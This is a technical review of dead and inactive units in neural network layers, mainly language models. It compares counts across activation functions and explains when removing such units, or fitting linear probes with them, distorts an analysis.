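Some recent language models use squared ReLU, which outputs z² when z is positive and zero otherwise. Like ReLU, it has zero output and zero gradient when z is negative, so a unit that never activates can get stuck. Unlike ReLU's slope, its slope of 2z shrinks as z approaches zero from above, which may slow a unit's drift towards inactivity. Whether this leads to fewer dead units in practice would have to be measured.

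Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, measured the share of zeros in two such models while developing a way to store activations in less memory. In Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that combines attention with other kinds of block, 92.73% of feedforward activations were zero across 256 batches, and the lowest figure for any batch was 91.76%. In Modded-NanoGPT, a 162-million-parameter model they trained themselves, the share started near 50% and rose quickly to 82%.

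Neither figure settles how many units are dead. In Nemotron-H, 7.27% of outputs are non-zero. The formula above allows all of these combinations:

| Dead share D | How often the average live unit would have to fire |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.3% of tokens |
| 50% | 14.5% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 73% |

The first three rows are all realistic, since live units in the small transformer fired on 3% to 31% of tokens, depending on the block. A fixed set of dead units would produce the steadiness from batch to batch, but so would a large number of live units that each fire on a small, stable share of the text.

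Zhu and colleagues report only the share of zeros, and there seems to be no well-known count of dead units for Nemotron-H or any other squared-ReLU language model. Such a count would be easy to make, because their storage format already includes a mask of non-zero activations. Nemotron-H has 24 feedforward blocks with 21,504 units each, so a running record of which units have ever fired needs 516,096 bits, or about 65 kilobytes. Until someone publishes a count, it is wrong to cite the 92.7% as evidence of dead units or to assume that there are none.

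### ReLU in gated blocks

Two groups have looked for dead units in models that use ReLU as the gate. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 47 billion tokens. The model has 28 layers with 8,960 units each. When it used ReLU throughout training, 94.8% of gate outputs were zero.

They identified dead units from the weights, without running any text through the model. They counted a unit as dead if the length of its row of gate weights was less than a thousandth of the average row length. Such a unit's input sum is close to zero for any input, so this rule doesn't mistake units that respond only to rare patterns for dead ones. A large fraction of the units were dead by this rule.

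Weight decay may explain why the rows became so small. The paper used the AdamW training algorithm, which multiplied each weight by 1 − 0.1η at every step, where η is the learning rate. A dead unit has no gradient to offset this shrinkage. The paper mentions two learning rates. With a peak of 0.003, about 47,000 steps of decay would shrink a dead unit's weights to slightly under a thousandth of their starting size, which is close to the cut-off. With a peak of 0.0008, they would shrink only to about a seventh, so something else would have to explain the remaining shrinkage.

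If weight decay is the reason, the rule probably undercounts dead units. A unit that died late in training would still have normal-sized weights, even if its input sum were negative on every token. So would most dead units in a model trained with little weight decay.

Lomeli and colleagues then trained a model with SiLU in the gate and switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training. The near-zero rows disappeared, and 79.9% of gate outputs were zero. SiLU passes some gradient to units with negative sums, so their weights keep changing and are less likely to shrink to near zero. Some units in the final ReLU model may still never fire, because a row of normal length can give a negative sum on every token.

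Cetin and colleagues counted dead units from activations instead. Their main model also has 1.5 billion parameters and a ReLU gate, with 5,632 units in each of 28 feedforward blocks. At the L1 penalty they recommend, more than 30% of these units are dead, or over 47,000 in the whole model. The penalised model averaged 46.2% over seven benchmarks and the unpenalised one 46.4%, so ordinary testing would not reveal the dead units.

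The paper describes these units as "permanently inactive", but the count covers only one training step.

The model in which added noise left almost no dead units was just as sparse, with 99.5% of outputs at zero on an average token. Cetin and colleagues also trained a model for 5,000 steps without a penalty, then gradually raised the penalty to 15 times the recommended strength. This again left almost no dead units, although 108 units fired on an average token instead of 29. A stronger penalty killed fewer units when it was introduced later, which fits their observation that units die very early in training.

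### GELU and SiLU

Most of the language models researchers study today do not use ReLU, and there are fewer counts of inactive units for these models. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) used one procedure on several models to test whether quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, creates dead units. They measured the output of the activation function in the first, middle and last blocks. They counted a unit in OPT as dead if its output was exactly zero throughout the dataset, and a unit in the other models as dead if its output stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. The table gives their results at 16-bit precision.

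| Model | Activation function | First block | Middle block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Llama-2's 0.05% is five or six units out of 11,008, and Mistral's 0.02% is about three out of 14,336. Quantization made almost no difference. With 4-bit weights, for example, the figure for OPT's first block was 23.43%. A researcher using a quantized model can therefore expect a similar number of inactive units, though not necessarily the same ones, because the study compared only totals.

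Singh and Sajjad suggest that SiLU explains the low counts in the last three rows, but part of the contrast comes from their rule for counting dead units. With ReLU, a unit counts as dead if its input sum z is never positive. Outside a narrow band around zero, where the output is also small, a GELU output is within 0.1 of zero only if z is below about −1.5, and a SiLU output only if z is below about −3.5.

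Suppose a unit's input sum varies between −3 and −1 over a whole dataset. With ReLU, the unit outputs only zeros and is dead. With SiLU, its output varies between about −0.28 and −0.14, so it counts as live. Counting it as live is reasonable when looking for units that carry no information, since its output does vary, but misleading when studying whether SiLU models train their units differently. A better measure for that comparison is the number of units whose input sum is negative on every example, because the test is the same for all three functions.

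In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, more than a fifth of the units in the first block kept their outputs between −0.1 and 0.1. This is a stricter requirement than having input sums that are never positive, so counting units by their input sums might well give an even higher share. But 0.1 is an absolute cut-off, and in a layer where typical outputs are small, a unit that varies within that range could still be doing something useful.

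The SiLU models also differ from Phi-2 and OPT in having gated blocks. In these blocks, the activation function produces only a gate value, which the model multiplies by a second number. A gate value of 0.1 can therefore still lead to a sizeable output if the second number is large. The training data and methods differ too, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to SiLU alone.

The number of dead units found also depends on the text and layers tested. Singh and Sajjad used five datasets of questions, reviews and comments. The datasets whose size they report have between 1,838 and 10,000 samples. They wrapped each sample in a fixed instruction, such as a request to answer only true or false. Their text is much narrower than that in the original OPT study, so some units may look dead only because the text contained no code or foreign languages. The study also covers only three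 blocks per model, so it would miss a cluster of dead units in, say, the third or fifth block.

### Where to expect inactive units in 2026

Recent model families such as Llama and Qwen mostly use SiLU gates, so exact zeros are rare in many of the models researchers now study. In Lomeli and colleagues' baseline SiLU model, exact zeros made up 0.0002% of the outputs. The risk is higher in older ReLU models, in models whose developers wanted sparse activations, and in newer squared-ReLU models, where the size of the problem is unknown.

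A model's activation function does not fully predict how many of its units are inactive. The *Aurora* paper suggests that unit death may be a general problem in models trained with Muon, an algorithm that some developers now use in place of Adam. If so, a model's training method could matter as much as its activation function, and it would be worth counting dead units in the early layers of any recent model trained with Muon.

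| Activation function | Models examined | Inactive units found | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | OPT; a six-layer research model | Over 70% in some early layers of OPT-66B; 87% in the research model's first block | Many dead units in early layers, few in late ones |
| ReLU gate | Two research models with 1.5 billion parameters | Over 30% on average with an activity penalty; many near-zero weight rows in the model without one | Many dead units, especially if the developers penalised activity from the start |
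| Squared ReLU | Nemotron-H-8B; Modded-NanoGPT | Only the share of zeros: 93% and 82% | Dead units are possible; count them before using the activations |
| GELU | Phi-2 | 22% within 0.1 of zero in the first block, almost none in the middle and last | Few exact zeros; possibly many weak units in the first block |
| SiLU gate | Llama-2-7B; Mistral-7B; Qwen 2.5 | At most 0.05% within 0.1 of zero, in three blocks per model | Few silent units; check for low variance, which a search for zeros would miss |

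## Can a unit that looks inactive still matter?

Researchers often count inactive units so they can leave them out of the analysis. Leaving out a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every example tested is safe for those examples, because the unit adds nothing to the next layer. It may still fire on other examples, and the rule of three limits how often it does so but not how strongly. A unit that fires rarely, outputs small negative values or always outputs the same value may look just as inactive, but deleting it can change what the network does.

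### Rare but decisive units

In a layer whose average output is 1, a unit that outputs 10 on one input in 1,000 and zero on the rest has a dormancy score of 0.01, so it counts as dormant at τ = 0.025. Suppose the next layer scores two answers, A and B, and the unit's weight on A is 0.5. When the unit fires, it adds 5 to A's score. If the other units give A a score of 2 and B a score of 4, the network outputs A with the unit (7 against 4) and B without it. Deleting the unit would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to miss, yet it could change the answer on every input where the unit fires.

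Variance is a better guide here than the dormancy score. The unit's outputs have a variance of about 0.1, slightly more than the 0.09 of a unit that stays near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the dormancy scores of the two units differ by a factor of 100.

Neither measure helps if the sample misses the rare inputs. In a batch of 256 examples, the larger of the two sizes that Sokar and colleagues used at τ = 0, the unit has a 77% chance of never firing and looking dead. If it does fire, its mean output is at least 0.039, so it isn't dormant at τ = 0.025. Only a larger sample would show it as dormant but not dead.

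In *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, Jin and Li (2026) compared deleting little-used units with setting them aside. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 300 units on five kinds of small grey-scale image, then changed how often each kind appeared. Digits and letters became common, cursive Japanese characters appeared in one task out of 20, and the other two kinds never returned.

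Every 100 updates, Jin and Li scored each unit by its share of a fixed budget. The share depends on the unit's average activity, its outgoing weights and the scores of the units it feeds. In one version, they deleted low-scoring units. In the other, they took low-scoring original units out of the computation but stored their weights, and put a unit back when its share on the current data would have been at least average. They call the stored units "dormant", but Sokar and colleagues use the word differently.

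Storing units instead of deleting them preserved more accuracy on the rare characters. With Adam, the gain was 3.8 points at the larger of two budgets and 4.6 at the smaller. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), it was 1.2 and 2.2 points, respectively. Accuracy on the common content was about the same either way. The stored units also tended to return when the rare content did. With Adam, a task with the rare characters triggered 122 to 151 returns, compared with 3 to 8 for a task with common content.

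The SGD results show that an ordinary test could easily miss the damage. At the smaller budget, deletion left accuracy on common content within 0.1 points of the full network's but lowered accuracy on rare characters by 5.0 points. Storing the units reduced that loss to 2.8 points.

Before deleting any units, Jin and Li also silenced each original unit in turn and recorded which content suffered most. With Adam and the larger budget, their rule later deleted 98% of the units whose silencing had changed nothing, but also 44% of those whose silencing had most harmed the common content. A low score is therefore useful for judging a large group of units but unreliable for any particular unit.

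The networks were tiny, and each comparison used five random seeds. Training continued throughout, with new units growing from well-used ones, so the gains reflect both what the stored units preserved and what the networks relearned. The score measures how much a unit is used, not whether it fires, so some of the deleted units were still firing.

### Small negative outputs

Many analyses treat the small negative outputs of GELU and SiLU units as "off". *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models use these values.

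They ran text through each model and collected every feedforward unit's input sums, using the gate sums in gated blocks. They rescaled each unit's sums to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then measured the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and a normal one. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They selected the 1% of units in each layer with the largest distances and replaced each of those units' input sums z with max(z, 0). This turned every negative activation-function output into zero and left the positive ones unchanged.

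In one control, they made the same change to a random 1% of units. In another, they did so to the units with the smallest distances, adding more until the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had risen about as much as in the main experiment. This required changing between 20% and 50% of the units in each layer, depending on the model.

The table shows accuracy on a test of about 350,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

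| Model | Unchanged | Selected 1% | Random 1% | Matched perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance, although the change affected only the negative values of one unit in a hundred. The matched control rules out a general loss of quality as the explanation in those two models. On a second grammar test with a wider range of constructions, the drops were much smaller, at 3.7 points for Llama, 5.4 for Mistral and 1.9 for Qwen. The evidence is therefore strongest for the dependencies in the first test, such as subject-verb agreement.

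Kong and colleagues also gave the models eight tests of science, common sense and reading. Changing the selected units lowered Llama's average score by about 4 points, and the matched control lowered it by about 11, the reverse of the pattern for grammar. Qwen's average fell by 2.0 points with the selected units and 1.7 with the control, so it didn't show this reversal. There is good evidence in two of the three models that these units have a special role in grammar.

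Another experiment kept the size of the negative outputs but flipped their sign. Doing this to the top 2% of units raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, so the sign of these small values matters as well as their size.

One unit in Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, suggests how negative values can carry information. Kong and colleagues looked for the pairs of similar inputs that the unit separated most widely, such as the words "for" and "the" in context. In eight of the top ten pairs, the unit's input sum was negative for both inputs. GELU gives different outputs for sums of −1 and −3, so later layers can use the difference, whereas ReLU would output zero for both.

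Counts that use a cut-off around zero, such as Singh and Sajjad's, can miss such differences. But Kong and colleagues chose units for the unusual shape of their distributions, not for low activity, and zeroing those units' positive values did more damage than zeroing their negative ones. Their results show that a negative value can matter, but not that a unit whose input sum is always negative matters.

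*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that in gated blocks, a slightly negative gate value reverses the sign of what a unit writes to the residual stream. Suppose the gate multiplies a value of 8. With a gate sum of 2, SiLU gives 1.76 and the unit outputs about 14. With a gate sum of −1, SiLU gives −0.27 and the unit outputs about −2.2, so it subtracts the direction it added before.

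### Keeping only the "active" units

Some studies select units by their weights instead of their outputs. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units to predict a number from artificial clustered data. It scored each ReLU or GELU unit by the length of its input weight vector times the absolute value of its output weight, and used a similar formula for gated units. It counted a unit as active if it belonged to the smallest set of units whose scores made up 99.9% of the total.

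To check this definition, they deleted all the other units and measured the error on new data. They then refitted the readout (the output weights and bias) while keeping the remaining hidden units fixed. The table gives the mean squared error in two experiments, with 25 and 50 clusters. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated units that use ReLU and SiLU, respectively, in the gate.

| Clusters | Function | Active units | Full network | Active units only | After refitting |
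|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ReLU | 3,879 | 0.0544 | 0.0851 | 0.0537 |
| 25 | GELU | 431 | 0.0235 | 0.0297 | 0.0240 |
| 25 | ReGLU | 406 | 0.0119 | 0.0119 | 0.0118 |
| 25 | SwiGLU | 249 | 0.0051 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| 50 | ReLU | 3,332 | 0.0305 | 0.0305 | 0.0301 |
| 50 | GELU | 502 | 0.0268 | 0.0357 | 0.0299 |
| 50 | ReGLU | 399 | 0.0107 | 0.0107 | 0.0106 |
| 50 | SwiGLU | 692 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |

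With 25 clusters, deleting about 217 units from the ReLU network raised its error by 56%, although those units together held at most 0.1% of the total score. Refitting removed the whole increase, so the deleted units had affected the output, but the remaining units already carried the information needed to replace them. In the GELU network with 50 clusters, refitting recovered only about two thirds of the loss. The gated networks barely changed, even though they lost more than 80% of their units.

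The ReLU result may have occurred because the score leaves out each unit's bias. A unit with tiny input weights and a positive bias outputs nearly the same positive number on every input, so deleting many such units would shift every prediction by nearly the same amount. A shift of about 0.18 would produce the observed rise in error. The rise was also almost the same on the training, validation and test data (0.032, 0.031 and 0.031), as expected from a constant shift, though losing a small varying signal could have a similar effect. Refitting the output bias alone would help distinguish these explanations, but Abedsoltan and colleagues refitted it together with the output weights.

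### Constant units act as biases

A unit with the same non-zero output on every input carries no information about the input, but it still affects the next layer. Let h be the unit's output, μ its mean and r its row of output weights. The unit's contribution is

h × r = μ × r + (h − μ) × r

The first term is the same for every input, so it acts as part of the next layer's bias. If h never varies, the second term is zero. Setting the unit to zero then removes the first term and shifts the layer's output by −μ × r on every input.

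The remedy is to add μ × r to the next layer's bias before deleting the unit. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) uses this method. The result is exact for a constant unit. For any other unit, the average squared error in its activation equals its variance, σ², while setting the unit to zero gives an error of μ² + σ². A unit with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an error of 0.01 with the bias correction and 25.01 when set to zero.

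Berisha and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. In DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, they removed the 20% of feedforward units with the lowest variance and moved their means into the biases. Accuracy fell from 81.73% to 80.87% without retraining. When they removed 55%, it fell to 57.58%, so some low-variance units do matter.

Variance is the optimal criterion only for the error in the unit's own activation. The error in the block's output is the unit's variance σ² times the squared length of its output weight vector r, so a unit with low variance and large output weights can matter more than one with higher variance but small weights. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) applies the same correction for the mean to language models. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) also includes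 the size of the weights in its score and measures activations on text from several domains. The wider sample is a sensible precaution, since a unit that is constant on news articles may vary on computer code.

Replacing a rarely active unit's output with its mean doesn't preserve the unit's effect. A unit that outputs 10 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.01, so the replacement is wrong by almost 10 on the inputs where the unit matters.

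The residual stream contains an extreme example of a constant that a network needs. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few enormous values in LLaMA2-7B, in two fixed coordinates and only at certain tokens, such as the first token of a text. The largest averaged about 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude in the same layer was about 0.2.

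"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" reports an experiment that replaced four unusually large activations in one early layer of LLaMA2-7B. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, roughly what guessing would give. Setting them to their means left accuracy at 68.94%. These activations are residual coordinates at particular tokens, not feedforward units, but the experiment shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter.

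Later work disputes whether models need such values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that changes to a model's design can suppress them without making it worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested the idea that models produce them because the residual stream lacks a stable channel for constants. It split the stream into two channels, and the massive values remained. A differently designed model might do without these values, but removing them from LLaMA2 after training still breaks it, so the dispute changes little for someone analysing a finished model.

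### When is it safe to exclude a unit?

A unit that looks inactive can still matter, depending on whether the researcher wants to describe how activations vary in a sample or to simplify the network. A constant unit adds nothing to the description, but its mean has to stay in the simplified network.

| Behaviour on the sample | Leave out when describing variation? | Delete from the network? |
|---|---|---|
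| Exactly zero on every example | Yes, for that sample | Harmless on that sample; other inputs may activate the unit |
| Zero for one class only | Only within that class | No |
| Fires rarely but strongly | No | Only if the rare inputs are irrelevant to the study |
| Small negative outputs that vary | No | Only after testing the effect |
| Same non-zero output on every example | Yes | Only after moving its contribution into the next bias |
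| Low score based on weights | Not on that basis alone | Only after measuring the error, with and without refitting |

Refitting the readout after deleting units can test whether the remaining units contain enough information for the task. It is misleading as an explanation of how the original network produced its output, because the refitted readout may use the remaining units differently. A deletion test meant to explain that output should leave all other weights unchanged, with results reported separately for rare kinds of input.

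## What do dead units do to a linear probe?

A linear probe gives each input a score

score = b + w_1h_1 + … + w_dh_d

where h_1 to h_d are the outputs of the layer's d units, and the researcher fits b and the weights w to labelled examples. If a unit is dead on the training examples, its term is always w × 0, so its weight has no effect on the scores or on the training error. A dead unit therefore can't make a probe more or less accurate on those examples. It can still cause trouble, because the fitting method has to give it some weight, and researchers often read the weights as a guide to which units matter. Units that fire on only a few examples do more harm, since the probe fits their weights to almost no data.

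### What weight does a dead unit get?

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. Let X be the table of activations, with a row for each example and a column for each unit, and let y be the list of labels. After centring both, the weights satisfy

XᵀXw = Xᵀy

For a dead unit, the matching row of XᵀX and the matching entry of Xᵀy are zero, so the unit's equation is 0 = 0. Any weight satisfies it, and XᵀX has no inverse. Some software stops with an error, and some returns an arbitrary weight. Even without dead units, a layer with more units than examples has no unique solution.

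Most practical methods add a rule for choosing among the equally good weight vectors. Minimum-norm least squares picks the shortest one. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights, which changes the dead unit's equation to λw = 0.

| Fitting method | Weight on a dead unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | Any number | Its equation reads 0 = 0 |
| Minimum-norm least squares | 0 | Any other weight lengthens the vector without reducing the error |
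| Ridge regression | 0 | Its equation reads λw = 0 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, fully fitted | 0 | Only the penalty acts on the weight |
| Logistic regression by gradient descent, no penalty | Its starting value | Its gradient is always zero |

When the probe's weight on a dead unit is zero, the live units get the same weights as if the researcher had deleted the dead column. These results follow from algebra, so they hold for any model and any number of dead units.

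### Leftover weights in a ranking

Gradient descent changes each probe weight in proportion to the average of (p − y) × h, where p is the probability the probe predicts, y is the true label (0 or 1), and h is the unit's activation. A dead unit's activation is always zero, so its weight never changes. A common default starts each weight at a random value between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of units in the layer. For 4,096 units, that range is −0.0156 to 0.0156, so the weights on dead units have an average absolute value of 0.0078 both before and after training.

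Weight decay removes these leftover weights only if it is strong enough. Under AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, a dead unit's weight keeps 99% of its starting value after 1,000 steps and needs about 460,000 steps to fall to 1%. Under plain Adam with the penalty in the loss, the penalty is the weight's only gradient. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so the weight moves by about 0.001 per step and gets close to zero within a few dozen steps. Starting all the weights at zero avoids the problem.

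Leftover weights on dead units matter most when a researcher ranks units by the size of their weights. Suppose a live unit has a weight of 0.005 and an output with a standard deviation of 50. A typical change in its output moves the probe's score by 0.25. A dead unit with a leftover weight of 0.0078 never moves the score, but it ranks higher. Multiplying each weight by its unit's standard deviation before ranking corrects this, because the dead unit's product is then zero. The top of the uncorrected ranking may still be reliable, since no leftover weight in this layer exceeds 0.0156 and strongly informative units may have larger weights.

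Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used a ranking of this kind in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They trained linear probes to predict grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, from the language model M-BERT, and scored each neuron by its average absolute weight over the attribute's labels. If dead units kept their initial probe weights, this averaging would give them similar scores and group them together in the ranking. With ten labels and 4,096 units, most dead units would score between 0.006 and 0.009, above any live unit whose learned weights were smaller. M-BERT is unlikely to have this problem, because the 768 coordinates they probed belong to the residual stream.

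They also ranked neurons without a probe, scoring each by the difference between its class means. A dead unit always scores zero on this measure.

Their main finding, which applies to weight rankings in general, is that high accuracy from the top-ranked neurons can reflect a good probe instead of a good ranking. They tested rankings from several methods with two kinds of probe, over 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In about half of the combinations, one kind of probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other kind did with its own best ranking.

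Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons inside M-BERT. Changing the neurons ranked highest by class means usually had the largest effect on the intended attribute, although that ranking had usually done worse than the other two in the probing tests. The effect also depended on the type of change. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving 50 neurons towards the other gender's mean changed the predicted word's gender, and nothing else about it, in 37% of cases, but setting the same 50 to zero never did. So a unit can be useful to a probe without being important to the model, even when no dead units affect the ranking.

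### Units that fire on three examples

Researchers often standardise activations before fitting a probe by subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A dead unit has a standard deviation of zero, so the division fails unless the software handles that case separately. This failure is easy to notice, but a unit that fires on only a handful of examples is standardised without any warning.

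Suppose a unit outputs a on 3 of 10,000 training examples and zero on the rest. Its firing rate is p = 0.0003, its mean is pa and its standard deviation is a√(p(1 − p)). When it fires, its standardised value is

(a − pa) ÷ a√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p) = √(9,997/3) ≈ 58

So each of the three examples lies about 58 standard deviations from the mean. The strength a cancels out, so a unit that outputs 0.001 on three examples has the same standardized values as one that outputs 100 on them. If a unit fires on 100 examples, each lies about 10 standard deviations from the mean, and if it fires on 1,000, each lies 3 away.

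The unit effectively marks three examples, and the probe can use it to correct whatever the other units get wrong about them. Let r be the average error, label minus score, that the other units leave on the three. If the unit is uncorrelated with the other units, ridge regression gives it a weight that adds approximately

r × Q/(Q + λ)

to the score whenever the unit fires, where Q is the sum of the squared values in the unit's column after centring. Without a penalty, the unit adds the whole of r, so the average error on the three examples becomes zero. The next table shows how much of the correction survives a penalty if the unit's raw output is 0.1.

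| Treatment of the column | Q | Share of r added, λ = 1 | Share of r added, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.03 | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| Standardised | 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% |
| Standardised, then clipped at 5 | 75 | 98.7% | 43% |

On the raw activations, even a light penalty nearly removes the unit from the probe. After standardising, the penalty has almost no effect, because standardising gives every live unit the same Q, however rarely it fires. Clipping extreme values helps only with a fairly strong penalty, because a lightly penalised weight grows to make up for the smaller input.

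The fitted correction is based on only three examples. If the researcher changed the label of one of them by 1, this unit alone would move that example's score by 1/3. For an ordinary unit, the shift averages 1/10,000. If the unit fired on a single example, the score would match the label exactly, even if the label was wrong.

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the probe decides by the sign of the score. All three examples have the label +1, but the other units give them an average score of −0.5, so r is 1.5. On the training data, using the unit can correct at most three answers, or 0.03% of the total. The probe is then tested on 10,000 examples of another kind of text, where the unit fires on 250 examples of each label. If the other units give the 250 negative examples a score of −1, the unit raises it to +0.5 and the probe gets them all wrong, so a weight fitted to three training examples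 lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

A validation set drawn from the original text would not reveal this, because the unit would fire on only about three in 10,000 examples. Standardising the test set with its own mean and standard deviation would also hide it. The unit's standardised value would fall from 58 to about 4.4 and its contribution from 1.5 to 0.11, but the researcher would no longer be testing the probe that the training data produced.

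Under ridge regression, a unit that was completely dead in training has a weight of zero, so it doesn't change the probe's score if it later starts to fire. A unit with a leftover weight does change the score. If 500 such units in the 4,096-unit layer each output 10 on the same test input, they add a random amount to the score with a standard deviation of about 2.

Without a penalty on the weights, logistic regression may also have no best finite weight for a unit that rarely fires. If a unit fires on only three training examples, its firing is unrelated to the label, and the two labels are equally common, those three examples have a one in four chance of sharing a label. When they do, the training loss keeps falling as the unit's weight grows, so the weight in the finished probe depends on when training stopped. In a layer with 100 of these units, this would happen to about 25.

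The simplest precaution is to leave out units that fire fewer than a minimum number of times, such as 30 or 100. When the property is rare, however, this can remove useful units. If the probe is meant to detect a surname that occurs only three times, the minimum would exclude a unit that fires only for that surname, even though it is the one the researcher wants to find. The remedy is to collect more examples of the name.

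### Probes that invert a covariance matrix

Some probes compute their weights directly from class averages. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the two classes' mean activation vectors, μ₁ − μ₀, as its weights. Linear discriminant analysis and the corrected mass-mean probe multiply that difference by the inverse of a covariance matrix:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is usually the within-class covariance. The correction gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. A dead unit makes Σ singular, so it has no inverse. A pseudo-inverse inverts only the directions with nonzero variance and gives the dead unit a weight of zero. Adding a small ridge term λ to each unit's variance also works, because the dead unit's mean difference is zero and zero divided by λ is zero.

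The pseudo-inverse does not protect against nearly dead units. Suppose each class has 5,000 examples, and the unit that fires three times does so only in the first class. Its mean difference is 0.0006a and its variance within the classes is about 0.0003a². If it is uncorrelated with the other units, its weight is 2/a, so it adds 2 to the score whenever it fires. By comparison, the contribution of an informative unit whose class means are one standard deviation apart changes by only 1 between those means.

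In the uncorrected mass-mean probe, the unit would contribute 0.0006a², or 0.000006 if it outputs 0.1. At that output, a ridge term of 0.01 reduces the corrected contribution from 2 to 0.0006. A pseudo-inverse would leave the corrected contribution at 2, because the usual software cut-off is close to rounding error, far below this unit's variance of 0.000003.

Shrinkage is a popular alternative to a fixed ridge term. It replaces the measured covariance matrix S with

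(1 − α)S + αvI

where v is the average variance over all d units, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. Dead units count towards d but add nothing to the total variance. If 90% of the units are dead, v is a tenth of its value for the live units alone. The dead units still get a weight of zero, so the whole effect falls on the live units, which now receive too little shrinkage.

Automatic rules for choosing α can make this worse. The widely used Ledoit–Wolf rule sets α to the estimated sampling error in S divided by the squared distance between S and vI. Adding dead units leaves the sampling error unchanged but increases the distance, so α falls as well. The table shows the effect for 1,000 examples and 100 live units that are truly uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1.

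| | Live units only | With 900 dead units added |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance, v | 1 | 0.1 |
| Estimated α | about 1 | about 0.1 |
| Amount added to each variance, αv | about 1 | about 0.01 |

With live units only, shrinkage recovers the correct answer of equal variance in every direction. With the dead units included, the amount added is 100 times smaller, and the live directions appear to differ in variance by a factor of up to 3.6, about the same as with no shrinkage. The probe then puts too much weight on the directions whose variance it underestimates. Removing the dead columns before calculating v fixes this completely. This example is a favourable case for shrinkage, so the change in α will often be smaller, but the fall in v depends only on the share of dead units.

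A probe that fits a separate Gaussian to each class also has trouble with class-selective dead units, because these units have no variance within the classes for which they are silent. The Gaussian probe in Antverg and Belinkov's study sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label. Their explanation is that some attributes have few or no informative neurons that follow a Gaussian distribution. They did not test ReLU units, but a ReLU unit's spike of exact zeros is not Gaussian either.

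A singular or nearly singular covariance matrix is not good evidence of dead units. In *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva (2026) studied networks with fixed random hidden units and a fitted linear output. Fitting that output is the same problem as fitting a linear probe on a frozen layer. They prove that as such a layer gets wider, the smallest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix (the variance in its least variable direction) approaches zero, because new units increasingly repeat what existing ones do. This part of the proof also holds for trained hidden units if their weights stay within fixed bounds.

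Their results also show why a ridge probe's complexity should be measured by its effective dimension rather than its nominal width. The part of the error that comes from limited data depends on the effective dimension, which is the sum of e/(e + λ) over the eigenvalues e of the covariance matrix, with λ on the scale of a variance. A dead unit adds 0/(0 + λ) = 0. With λ = 0.1, a layer of 100 uncorrelated live units with a variance of 1 has an effective dimension of about 91, and adding 900 dead units leaves it at 91. A nearly dead unit with a variance of 0.000003 adds only 0.00003, but after standardisation its variance is 1 and it adds 0.91, as much as any other unit.

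### Comparing layers and models

Researchers often train a probe on each layer and compare the results to see where a network represents some property. Dead units don't bias this comparison if the probes use every unit and have a well-chosen regularization penalty. A layer with more live units may still do better, but that is a real difference in what a linear probe can extract from each layer.

Sampling a fixed number of units from each layer biases the comparison towards narrow layers, where the sample is a larger share of the total. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took 1,000 random features from each layer of the image classifier Inception v3, because the largest layer they probed had 426,320. They acknowledged the bias and found no simple way to make the comparison fair.

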